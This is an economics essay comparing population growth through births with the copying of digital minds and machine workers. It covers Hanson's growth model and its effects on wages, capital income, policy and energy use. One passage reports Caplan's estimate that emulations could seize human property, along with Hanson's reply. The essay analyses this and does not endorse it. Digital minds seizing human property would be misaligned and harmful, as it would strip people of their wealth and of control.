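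A computer is worth buying if it earns enough to cover interest and its own loss in value:

earnings per year = (interest rate + p) × price

where p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Suppose the hardware for one machine worker costs $100,000 and interest is 5%. If prices halve every two years, p is about 35%, so the machine has to earn about $40,000 a year. Nobody will buy one if people do the same work for $30,000. Two years later the machine has to earn only $20,000, and investors start buying.

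Machine workers are always possible in the model but too expensive at first, so there is no date at which someone invents machine intelligence. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages would eventually make machine workers profitable even if they never got cheaper.

### The growth formula

Hanson looks for steady growth, in which output Y grows at a constant rate g and the interest rate stays the same. Investors add ordinary capital K until its marginal product, β × Y/K, equals the interest rate. Since the interest rate is constant, Y/K must be constant too, so K grows as fast as output.

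As computers get cheaper, an additional computer needs to add less output to be worth buying, so the marginal product of computers, γ × Y/M, falls at the rate p. M therefore grows at g + p, because spending on computers grows with output at the rate g, and the amount of computing each dollar buys grows at the rate p.

Before machine workers pay, labour grows with the human population, at a rate n. If a is the growth rate of general technology, adding up the contributions gives

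g = a + α·n + β·g + γ·(g + p)

and solving for g gives

g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machine workers pay, investors buy them until labour's marginal product equals that of computers. Labour then grows at g + p too, however many children people have. Replacing n with g + p and solving again gives

g = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

This is the first formula with α set to 0 and γ raised to α + γ.

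Hanson calls his example conservative. It sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with population growing at 1.5% a year, technology at 1% and computer prices halving every two years:

before: (0.010 + 0.004 + 0.007) / 0.48 = 4.3%

after: (0.010 + 0.094) / 0.23 = 45%

Output doubles every 16 years before the change and every 18 months after it. The numerator becomes five times as large because labour now gets cheaper as fast as ordinary computers do, and labour matters much more to output than they do. The denominator halves because extra output can now buy labour. The larger numerator alone would raise growth to 22%, and the smaller denominator alone would raise it to 9%.

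Hanson knew that 45% would look absurd, and pointed to his own extrapolation of past growth. Its median forecast was that the economy would double every one to two years from around 2025. That has not happened. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), months before he announced the model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), he had estimated that the change was about 150 years away. The date depends on when machines can do most jobs more cheaply than people, which the growth formula doesn't determine.

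### Births and copies compared

The illustrative comparison below keeps all the values in Hanson's paper except how fast labour grows. The comparison does not appear in the paper.

| Source of new workers | Growth of labour | Growth of output | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births, at Hanson's rate | 1.5% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Births at the biological ceiling | 4% | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Births, with 20 surviving children each at age 25 | 12% | 9.8% | 7 years |
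| Copies of machine workers | 80% | 45% | 18 months |

Births at the 4% ceiling raise output growth by only 1.3 percentage points. Each extra point of population growth adds about half a point to output growth, even after investors have supplied the extra capital.

To match 45% annual output growth through births alone, the population would have to grow by about 80% a year. This matches the growth of total labour in the model once machines replace people, with 45% coming from rising output and 35% from falling prices. With 20-year generations, each person would need about e^16, or more than 8 million, surviving children. If people became parents at 15, they would still need about 150,000 each.

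For hardware, 80% is less outlandish, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently grown faster than that. But much of that growth came from rising spending on chips, while the model holds the share of output spent on computers constant.

These are long-run rates, and neither route would reach them immediately. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, because today's economy makes few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. Children would need about two decades before they could work.

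### Hanson's variations

People might pay extra to be served by a human. If such jobs keep the exponent on human labour at 0.05 instead of letting it fall to zero, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, which is growth of 31% a year. Births at the 4% ceiling would add less than half a percentage point. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) separates work that is essential to growth from work that isn't. In that model, computers take over all the essential work, so computing power still drives growth even if people do some of the rest.

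Another variation replaces fixed rates of progress with learning by doing, in which technology improves as people produce more, and computers get cheaper as factories make more of them. Hanson picks learning rates that reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. If machines then take over less than 4% of labour's role, output doubles every 13 months. If they take over slightly more, growth accelerates without limit. The change is abrupt because the chosen learning rates already put the economy close to runaway growth. The variation is therefore better evidence that learning could matter a lot than that so little automation would be enough to speed up growth this much.

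Learning by doing would also increase the economic growth that births produce. Before machines take over, economic growth in this variation is proportional to population growth, so births that raised population growth to the 4% ceiling would raise economic growth from 4.3% to about 11%.

In the basic model, computers become able to do every job at the same moment. Hanson therefore also considers a version that ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers, with computers taking the lowest-ranked jobs first and moving up the ranking as they get cheaper. Suppose people's advantage is three times as large in a job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in one a quarter of the way up. Computers could then go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years if their prices halved every two years and output per person grew by an average of 22% a year.

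The table illustrates this version with Hanson's exponents. It holds the share of automated jobs fixed at each level and leaves out the temporary effects of the moving border.

| Jobs done by machines | Output growth, population growing at 1.5% | Output growth, population growing at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (the starting point) | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| 25% | 8.4% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 16% | 17% |
| 75% | 27% | 28% |
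| 100% | 45% | 45% |

More than half of the increase comes once machines do half the jobs. Hanson gets similar results from a third version, which separates hardware from software and raw labour from education, even though only hardware gets cheaper quickly in that version.

### If computers stop getting cheaper

The advantage of copying in this model comes almost entirely from falling computer prices. If p were zero, growth after machines replaced labour would be 0.01/0.23, or 4.3%. Labour would grow at the same rate, which is barely above the biological ceiling for births.

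Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. That is slightly faster than Hanson assumed, but it came in spurts. Progress was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then computing power per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These illustrative figures show how much depends on the trend:

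| Growth in computing per dollar | Output growth once machines replace labour | Surviving children per person needed to match it (20-year generations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 2.4 |
| 6% a year | 11% | 30 |
| Doubling every two years (Hanson) | 45% | 8 million |
| 49% a year | 51% | 80 million |

Some AI hardware prices are rising in late 2026. Nvidia has told large customers that many of its AI servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers*. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports increases of up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts. The main cause is a memory shortage. Three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the standard type of memory, and the head of one expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according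 to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

A shortage of a few years wouldn't end a decades-long trend, but it exposes a weakness in Hanson's model, in which prices fall at a fixed rate however much people buy. If investors rushed to buy machine workers, they would bid up the price of chips and memory until producers built new factories. This assumption favours copying, at least in the early years.

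It also assumes that a whole machine worker gets cheaper as fast as a computer, although many jobs need a robot body made of metal and motors. Trammell and Korinek consider a variant in which technology improves equipment but not the machines that replace workers. With Hanson's numbers, growth after the change would be only 7.4%. Births could match that if each person had 4.4 surviving children and generations lasted 20 years. Better software would raise growth, because it lets the same chips run more digital minds. The 45% figure therefore fits office work better than construction.

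### Building time, wear and saving

In Hanson's model, factories and computers start work as soon as investors pay for them, and they never wear out. Neither assumption changes the long-run growth rate in his formula, which depends on technical progress, falling prices and the exponents. But both make machine workers profitable sooner. If the $100,000 machine also lost 20% of its value to wear each year, it would have to earn $60,000 a year instead of $40,000. With prices halving every two years, that would delay the first purchases by about 14 months.

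The model also leaves out the time children need to grow up. This omission favours births, since a chip factory takes a few years to build and a worker takes about 20 to raise.

Whether industry could physically expand at 45% a year is a separate question. *The AI Industrial Explosion* answers it by calculating how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its own factories, robots and power stations if it reinvested everything and had no new technology beyond the automation itself. The calculation accounts for wear and uses US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another and what equipment they use.

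With plants running day and night, apart from normal maintenance, growth is 79% a year. It falls to 60% if buildings and other structures take an average of one year to become useful, and to 49% if they take two. A combined estimate, with shorter delays but costlier mining and energy, gives 59%. The tables describe American industry in 2017, which was designed around human workers, so an economy built for robots might grow faster.

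Growth of 45% is physically possible on these figures, but the economy would have to reinvest about three-quarters of its output. Hanson's model implies a similar share if people discount the future at 3% a year, the rate in his 1998 essay. Binder says people today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but he expects competition between countries and companies to push reinvestment up. With a more moderate saving rate, the combined estimate falls to 32% a year, which is well below Hanson's figure but almost six times the 5.6% that births at the ceiling would give.

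### Fixed resources and bottlenecks

Hanson's model doesn't explicitly include land or raw materials, but its exponents add up to 0.77, and the missing 0.23 acts like a fixed input that accounts for 23% of production. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5%, so on this point Hanson probably understates how fast copying could make the economy grow.

With computer prices constant and technology growing at 1% a year, the economy grows 4.3% a year after machines replace labour if the fixed share is 23%, but 20% a year if it is 5%. At the lower share, copying could far outpace births even without cheaper computers. Hanson also raised all the exponents by 20%, which leaves a fixed share of under 8%, and lowered technical progress to keep growth before the change about the same. Output then doubled in less than six months.

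The model could also err in the opposite direction, because in a Cobb–Douglas economy more of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. If some resource had no substitute, it would eventually stop growth however many workers there were, and the digital route would reach that limit sooner. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to constrain growth in the foreseeable future.

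A similar problem arises with jobs that machines can't do. Hanson warned in his 1998 essay that any input that improves more slowly than the rest becomes a bottleneck. For example, almost free electricity generation would change little at first, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, find that past growth came mainly from handing tasks to machines that improve faster than people do, which is also how Hanson's economy grows. But they argue that the tasks that improve most slowly are weak links that hold back explosive growth.

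This is the most serious doubt about the 45% figure, because Hanson's formula lets abundant machine work make up for scarce human work too easily. Binder replies that people whose tasks are automated can move to the tasks that remain. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, production could grow 20-fold before more people were needed. At 45% a year that would take less than seven years, and children born during that time would still be too young to work.

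## What each route does to wages and incomes

Adding workers, whether human or digital, lowers wages if nothing else changes. What happens to wages therefore depends on whether the number of workers grows faster than the capital, ideas and land that make their work valuable. In Hanson's growth model, once machines replace labour, output doubles every 18 months but wages halve every two years. If people instead had as many children as biologically possible, wages would still grow, but more slowly.

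### When more births lower pay

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outgrow production and drive wages down to subsistence cost, the least a worker must earn to survive. The Malthusian dynamics in Kremer's model would return only if people had more children when they earned more and population could outgrow the rest of the economy.

Neither condition holds today. People have had fewer children as they have become richer, and output has grown faster than population. Bostrom (2009) put population growth at just over 1% a year and output growth at about 3%.

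Much faster population growth need not change this. Until machines replace labour in Hanson's model, wages grow as fast as output per worker. These illustrative figures come from his formula:

| Population growth | Output growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Hanson's rate) | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 4% (biological ceiling) | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| 7.4% | 7.4% | 0 |
| 12% (20 surviving children each at age 25) | 9.8% | −2.2% |

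Wages would fall only if population grew by more than 7.4% a year, which would require something like artificial wombs and robot childcare. Even if population grew by 12% a year, wages would take about 31 years to halve.

Cato Unbound's *Sure, I Can Make a Bet* (2011) argues that, at current rates of technological advance, population growth might slow the rise in incomes but will not reverse it. It uses farmland to test whether land is becoming scarce. Land in Iowa was selling for up to $8,200 an acre, which implies a rent of only about $240 an acre per year for very rich soil. But the essay accepts that the recent rise in land prices could be the start of a new scarcity.

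Natural selection could eventually bring back large families, but Bostrom expects this to take many generations. Hanson made the same point in 1994 and argued that copying digital minds would remove the delay.

### The contract lawyer

Hanson's argument about copying starts with one emulated contract lawyer, who doesn't mind either way whether there are more minds like hers. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Hanson then needs three premises:

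- A copy can start life in debt. If its wages will cover its living costs and the repayments on its hardware, nobody has to give it any savings.
- At least a few capable lawyers will agree to a copy whenever its pay would be above their minimum.
- They can go on copying until pay has fallen to that minimum.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. Most emulated lawyers would refuse to make a copy that earned less than $80,000, but one would accept $25,000. Once pay drops below $80,000, the others stop copying themselves, but she continues, and pay keeps falling towards $25,000. By then there are more contract lawyers than before, many of the original ones have lost their work, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

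Fast copying leaves the rest of the economy little time to adjust. With the illustrative labour exponent of 0.6 used earlier, and everything else fixed, a 32-fold increase in the number of workers cuts wages across the economy by three-quarters. Copies multiplying at 80% a year would reach that number in a little over four years. A population growing at 4% a year through births would take 87 years, and by then investment and new ideas would probably have more than made up the loss.

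**Credit.** Lenders will finance copies only if they expect repayment. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse anyone whose other copies had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole family of copies jointly. Both would need legal support. If a copy could easily avoid repaying its debts, lenders would want savings first, and copying would slow. Credit is still the safest of the premises, because companies already finance the hardware for designed AI and keep what it earns.

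Few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence pay. Hanson's argument requires only enough willing people to prevent a conspiracy to keep wages up, since those who accept low pay will have the most copies. He expects spending that doesn't raise output to disappear, but he doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible. A family that copied itself just to be numerous would run out of money, while one that paid for rest or training would get the money back if these made its members more productive.

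For designed AI, the premise becomes that owners want profits, which is easier to accept.

**Agreements and licence fees.** Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, in a passage reprinted by Econlib, makes near-subsistence wages depend on emulations not organising to avoid competition. One family of copies could limit its own numbers to keep its price up, and the 1994 essay expects some families to do so. But the price will not stay up for long once a second family can do the same work. Hanson told Gizmodo that pay in each type of job would fall to

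wage = h + T/N + x

where h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training, N is the number of trained copies and x is whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. As before, training adds little to the cost of each copy once enough copies share it.

For designed AI, x is the owner's licence fee. Suppose the hardware costs $10,000 a year and a person doing the same work costs $60,000. An owner with no rivals could charge nearly $50,000, and human wages would hardly fall at first. Two owners with equally good models would undercut each other until the fee barely covered development costs. Models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K2.6, also hold down the fee for any job they can do.

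A legal limit on copying digital minds would keep wages up, but Hanson expects that some country would allow copying unless there were a strong international agreement against it. A contract drafted abroad is as useful as one drafted at home, so a national limit would protect local lawyers, for example, only if the country also kept out foreign digital work.

The variety of skills that jobs require would delay the fall in pay more than prevent it. The first emulations would lack good bodies, so Hanson thinks janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers. Copies of one person would also think alike, which would be a handicap in creative work, though a large family of identical contract lawyers might benefit from a shared reputation. But if no emulation knew a trade, lenders could pay for a copy to learn it, as long as the wage covered the cost of learning.

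Copying would also remove most of the extra pay that talented people earn now. *The Age of Em* points out that the most skilled emulations could be as plentiful as any others, so pay would vary mainly with the cost of training. Employers would hire more lawyers relative to janitors, because lawyers would no longer be so expensive. More births don't have this effect, because doubling the size of a generation doubles the number of clients as well as the number of brilliant lawyers.

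### Wages and income from capital

Three incomes matter: the wage of a digital mind, the wage of a human and human income from capital. Where digital minds and people do the same work, their wages fall together, because no employer will pay a person more than a digital mind costs. A digital mind can survive falling wages because its subsistence cost falls with the price of hardware. A person still needs food and housing, and Hanson warns that wages could fall below what a human needs to live on.

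Meanwhile, income from capital soars because the cheap workers need buildings, machines and computers, and whoever owns these receives most of what the economy produces. The table uses Hanson's growth rates to show this for someone who starts with $40,000 in wages and $10,000 from an average holding of capital. It assumes that people as a group keep a constant share of all capital, including machine workers.

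| Years after machines replace labour | Wage | Income from capital | Total | Total with no capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $44,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $57,000 | $67,000 | $10,000 |
| 6 | $5,000 | $136,000 | $141,000 | $5,000 |

The average owner is better off within four years, at least on paper. But people can keep their share of a fast-growing stock of capital only by reinvesting most of what it earns, so even average owners might have some lean years before they got rich. If they spent a quarter of their capital income and all of their wages, they would have $26,000 to spend in year two, $24,000 in year four and $39,000 in year six.

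Anyone who lives on wages alone is left out, including most young people, whose main asset is their future work, and most people in poor countries. People who have put all their savings into one house are also at risk, since its value might not rise with the rest of the economy. Hanson's essay suggests letting people exchange a share of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to do this early, because once investors expected wages to collapse, a claim on future wages would buy very little.

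Highly copied emulations would also have little wealth each. Hanson doesn't count this as a loss to them, because they would have chosen many poorer copies over a single rich one. This defence holds only if they chose freely, which his fellow economist Bryan Caplan doubts.

### Caplan's criticisms

Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of emulations to be slaves in practice. He argues that most people would not see them as human, so the law would not treat them as human either. Their creators could choose docile people to copy, run a few dozen test copies to find out how much each could do, and then threaten the rest with pain if they did less. Caplan doesn't think emulations would be conscious, so he regards this as a very good outcome for humanity.

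Hanson argues in his reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, that threats of pain work only for routine, physical labour. Employers who want workers to be creative or persuasive mostly motivate them in other ways, and emulations would be copies of the most productive people alive. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, adds that if an owner checked on a fast emulation once a day, the emulation would experience three or four years between checks. These are good reasons to doubt that slavery would be the most productive arrangement for skilled work, but they don't show that nobody would use it.

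Whether emulations are enslaved or free may affect human incomes less than it sounds, though it would matter far more to the emulations. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. A lender with a claim on an emulation's wages has part of the right to its income, but no control over its pain or actions. If competition has already pushed wages close to the cost of hardware, an owner can take little more than a lender can.

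Caplan also objects to Hanson's description of humans in this economy as marginalised. He writes that if subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginal, however little they worked. Hanson answers that many people dislike the idea of no longer being at the centre of events, even when they understand that they would be rich.

Humans would stay rich only as long as they kept their property. In Hanson's book, emulations live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance in a single human year would be about 40%, which is correct if the year spans 100 generations. Hanson replies that he offered only a reasonable hope that people would keep their wealth. Caplan's calculation assumes that each generation's risk is independent. If the same laws and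 loyalties carried over from one generation to the next, the yearly risk could be much lower.

Caplan would also be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, because he expects regulations and shortages to hold them back. In the table above, the average owner needs fast growth to make up for falling wages. If output grew at only 8.6% a year while wages still halved every two years, the same person would have an income of about $20,000 in year six, less than half the starting amount. But the same obstacles would probably slow copying too, which would protect wages for longer.

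### Why other models give different wages

Restrepo finds that human wages level off instead of falling towards zero. Computing power is always scarce in this model, so a worker is worth the computing power that the worker saves:

wage = A × computing power needed to replace the worker

where A is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. If replacing an accountant takes computing power that could otherwise produce $30,000 of output a year, the accountant's wage tends towards $30,000. It then stays there however rich the economy becomes, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

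The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what else production needs. In Hanson's economy, computers multiply faster than factories and other capital, so each additional computer adds less output, and the wage of anyone a computer can replace falls too. In Restrepo's, computing power (including the energy and machines needed for physical work) can do everything essential, so no other input runs short and A stays constant in the long run.

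Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before AI. Imagined as a test, a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces what it used to. If that were more than the group earns in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already maximises output, so the group's wages must be at least as high as before. The proof assumes that human skill and computing power are the only scarce inputs. In reality, the workers would also need land and materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages alone. It still holds for wages plus the income from land and other scarce inputs, but people who own no land could end up with less than before.

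Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and automation moves steadily up the ranking. People displaced from automated tasks crowd into those that remain. Pay rises anyway if investors supply enough machines for the automated tasks, because the remaining human tasks then become the bottleneck. If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, labour stays scarce only as long as

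capital per worker > Φ / (1 − Φ)

with capital measured so that one unit does as much as one worker on an automated task. The right-hand side is 4 when machines can do 80% of tasks, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. In their simulations, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Without further investment, wages would therefore drop to the return on a unit of capital once machines could do 82% of tasks. Doubling the number of workers through births would halve capital per worker and bring that point forward to 70%, so a baby boom could make automation harder on wages.

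In one simulation, all tasks become automatable within 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth reaches 18% a year. If all tasks become automatable within five years instead, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of tasks that only people can do. Wages collapse at first, but they recover from about year nine as investment catches up. A temporary collapse would therefore look much the same as a permanent one for several years.

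Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, and labour and capital are the only scarce inputs, wages return to their old level once investors have supplied enough capital for the larger workforce. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, although those in the most similar jobs may lose. The same analysis applies to children who grow up and enter the workforce.

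Robots can still reduce wages if they draw investment away from the equipment that people use. For example, a building firm might buy robots instead of replacing its crew's cranes. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, people and equipment work together in one sector and robots work alone in another. If equipment accounts for a third of the human sector's output, wages rise only if the technology that makes workers more productive improves more than half as fast as robots do.

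A fixed supply of land makes falling wages more likely. If technology improves only machines, whether wages fall depends on how easily employers can replace people with machines. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which employers raise the ratio of machines to workers when the cost of workers rises 1% relative to that of machines. If land accounts for 5% of output, wages rise in Trammell and Korinek's model as long as this elasticity is below 20. If the fixed share is 23%, as in Hanson's example, the elasticity has to be below about 4. Most estimates for existing machines are no higher than 1, but for a digital mind that can do any job as well as a person, the elasticity is infinite and wages fall.

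Better technology could offset this. Korinek and Suh find that if AI also automates research, wages can start rising again after a collapse, because each worker, like each machine, becomes more productive. Their model of this case leaves out fixed resources, which they expect to become a constraint eventually.

### Demand for human work

People may also want some services from other people even if a machine could provide them. Hanson allows for this in the version of his model where human-only jobs keep an exponent of 0.05. In that version, wages rise with output per person, though a rough calculation with his numbers suggests they would first fall by more than half over two and a half years, because most people would still be competing with machines. They would then grow by about 30% a year and return to their old level three years later.

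Korinek, cited in his review with Trammell, suggests that people might keep working in childcare, sport, the arts, religion and the oversight of AI. Horses and sailboats offer some support. They do a much smaller share of the world's work than they once did, but total spending on them has not fallen towards zero. (This helps the owners of a few riding horses more than it would have helped the millions of horses that once pulled carts.)

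Korinek and Suh describe priests and judges as "nostalgic jobs", which society may reserve for people, but they note that such jobs might not last. Defendants might demand AI judges if these were clearly fairer than human ones, and people might eventually be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Restrepo similarly argues that a therapy patient might prefer a human to an equally good machine, but would probably accept a machine that was always available and combined the skills of the world's best therapists. If enough computing power can always substitute for a human, its cost sets an upper limit on the human's wage. Wages in such jobs can keep rising with output only if customers refuse the machine however good it gets.

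The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thinks smart machines will always complement people. In his example, a doctor might leave diagnosis to machines and act more as a friend and motivational coach. People who work well with the machines would become extremely wealthy and pay others well for personal services. He appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

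Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is worthwhile, but the wage may be too low to live on. If a machine costing $2,000 a year could do everything a servant does, the servant would have to accept about $2,000 or find an employer who wanted a human. Cowen's optimism therefore depends on rich people continuing to prefer human workers and being willing to spend a lot on them. More births would divide that spending among more workers. In Hanson's version with human-only jobs, population growth at the 4% ceiling would reduce wage growth by about two percentage points, which matters little while wages are growing by 30% a year.

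### Who pays for a new mind's start in life

If wages no longer support people, they will need income from capital or the state. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's argument that the source of this income affects how many minds there will be. If each new mind receives resources from a common pool, those most inclined to multiply will do so until the pool can support no more. This need not happen if new minds receive their resources from whoever made them.

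Suppose a public fund pays out $1 trillion a year, divided equally among 10 million digital minds, so that each receives $100,000. A mind that copies itself gains a second share for its family, but everyone's share shrinks slightly. Even if most minds don't copy themselves, the few that do can multiply until there are a billion minds, each receiving only the $1,000 a year it costs to run. If the total population doubled every nine months, this would take five years. Now suppose each mind has its own $100,000 a year and must support its copies from that. A mind that makes 99 copies leaves each member of its family with $1,000, but everyone else still has $100,000.

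Public schools and child benefits are also common pools, and large families draw more from them. They rarely run out because parents still bear much of the cost of each child and most don't want many children. Population also grows much more slowly through births. If 10 million people shared the same fund and each needed $10,000 a year to live, population growth at the 4% ceiling would take 58 years to exhaust it, which leaves plenty of time to change the rules.

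Leaving it to makers to endow the digital minds they create protects other people's income from capital, but not their wages. In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer gives her copy nothing and lets it borrow, so her copies would still multiply and compete for work. To slow their growth, the law would have to require whoever makes a copy to give it enough capital to live on. This would make copying much more expensive and give investors a strong incentive to evade the requirement.

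### Taxes, copying limits and shared capital

Hanson prefers taxing copies to banning them. Under a tax, total wealth would grow more slowly than with untaxed copying but faster than under a ban, and the proceeds could compensate people who lost their wages. If a digital worker costs $10,000 a year, an annual tax of $5,000 would let a person doing the same job earn up to $15,000. Taxing a billion digital workers at that rate would raise $5 trillion a year, or about $600 for every person alive.

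The tax looks less fair if digital minds count as people. Hanson notes that it would then take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich. *Em Redistribution* points out that an ordinary welfare system that included emulations would transfer money from humans to them, since a typical emulation would have less than the poorest human. The case for such transfers might be stronger if digital minds gained more wellbeing than humans from the same resources, a possibility that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* explores. Support for humans who lose their wages may therefore depend on treating humans and digital minds differently, which would be easier to justify if digital minds were not conscious.

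Limits on copying or automation can protect wages directly, but they reduce output by a growing amount. Korinek and Suh calculate the pace of automation that would maximise long-run wage growth in their 20-year scenario. The government would not need to slow automation until about year 14, and doing so from then on would keep wages growing instead of letting them collapse. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually approach 100% of what the economy could have produced. A government could therefore use a temporary limit to give people time to acquire capital, but a permanent limit would become harder to defend each year. The case for limiting births would be much weaker, because it would restrict a basic freedom and, in Hanson's model, holding population growth at 1.5% instead of 4% would raise wage growth by only 1.2 percentage points.

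Sharing the returns on capital would change who benefits from growth without changing growth itself. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. A proposal quoted in *Superintelligence 17* would have the government buy each citizen a diversified portfolio of shares when they turn 18, with restrictions on selling it early. Dividends would rise as wages fell. The government would have to buy the shares before their prices reflected the coming profits, or tax the owners later. A national fund would not help people in other countries unless their governments could afford one too.

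*Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, predicts that humans will do well if they own some capital, keep it and don't multiply too fast. In Hanson's economy, even if population grew at the 4% ceiling, capital income per person would still grow by 41% a year, compared with 44% at his own rate of 1.5%. A fund that gave shares to every new adult could therefore support large families. If copies could also claim shares, the number of claimants would grow by about 80% a year while output grew by 45%, and the amount for each would fall by roughly 30% a year. The fund could last only if it excluded copies or charged their makers for each new claim.

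## Energy, land and materials per mind

Income from capital is a claim on output, and producing output takes energy, land and materials. A digital mind could eventually need far less of these than a person does. Copying digital minds could still raise total use much faster than births could, because digital minds could multiply much faster than people.

### What one more worker needs

A person needs food, housing, transport and about two decades of upbringing before starting work. The human body runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses 20, but world energy use is about 20 trillion watts, or 2,500 watts per person. At that rate, raising a child to age 20 takes as much energy as a brain would use in 2,500 years.

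A digital mind needs chips, electricity, cooling and, for physical work, a robot body. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that. If H100s run at 40% of their maximum speed, as in the New Carlisle illustration, a digital worker that needs 10^15 operations a second takes about 1.3 chips and 1,800 watts. One that needs 10^16 takes ten times as many chips and watts.

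| What uses the power | Watts |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 |
| Human body, including the brain | 100 |
| One person's share of world energy use | 2,500 |
| Digital worker on H100s, at 10^15 operations a second | 1,800 |
| Digital worker on H100s, at 10^16 operations a second | 18,000 |

Whether a digital worker uses less energy than a person depends on how much computation human-level work takes, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. A digital worker running around the clock works as many hours as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so a continuous draw of 1,800 watts comes to about 430 watts per full-time job. But a person who loses a job to a machine still eats, travels and heats a home, so the machine's energy use adds to the person's instead of replacing it.

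A digital worker that draws 1,800 watts today uses about $1,600 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the cost of its hardware. Both costs should fall. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers a case in which the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year. Each digital mind would then use 1/120 as much power as a human, or about 21 watts if the human uses 2,500, which is almost the same as a brain.

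In 1994, Hanson described an emulation with a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall that thinks and moves about 260 times as fast as a person and uses 16 watts. Each hour of its experience would take less than 1/300 of the energy a brain uses. He wrote that billions of them could live in one high-rise, given enough power and cooling. A billion would draw 16 gigawatts, so removing the heat would be much harder than finding the floor space. The design relies on molecular-scale mechanical computers that nobody has built.

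Kolasi points out in *The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* that AI also needs water, metals, steel and cement for data centres, and cables to connect them. Robots add to the demand for materials. If the materials in a 70-kilogram robot took 100 megajoules per kilogram to produce, making them would use as much energy as running the robot at 100 watts for more than two years.

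In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. One reason, which Shulman gives in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that better mining technology and more energy make lower-grade ores usable. A shortage of metal then becomes a need for more energy.

### Less per mind, more in total

Total use depends on the number of minds as well as on what each one needs:

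growth of total use = growth in the number of minds − rate at which use per mind falls

In Hanson's growth model, the number of machine workers grows at about 80% a year. If the energy each one needs fell by 35% a year, as computer prices do in the model, their total energy use would still grow at 45% a year.

If each digital worker used 1,800 watts, one for every person alive would use about 14 terawatts and raise world energy use by 70%. At 20 watts each, the increase would be less than 1%. But owners would have little reason to stop at one per person, because minds that cheap to run would be worth using for jobs nobody would pay a human to do.

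### Births and climate

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) finds that large differences in future births would barely change global warming. It uses a standard model of the economy and climate to compare two futures. In the first, fertility stays low and world population eventually shrinks. In the second, every country below replacement fertility returns to it immediately, and population levels off at about 13.5 billion. By 2200, the second future has about 6 billion more people, but warming reaches 4.25°C instead of 4.17°C. If emissions fall much more slowly, warming reaches 6.36°C in the second future and 5.89°C in the first.

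The difference is small because population changes slowly. The two populations differ by less than 10% until about 2080, and by then each person emits much less. If emissions per person fall at a rate d while population grows at a rate g, total emissions from now on are

future emissions = E / (d − g)

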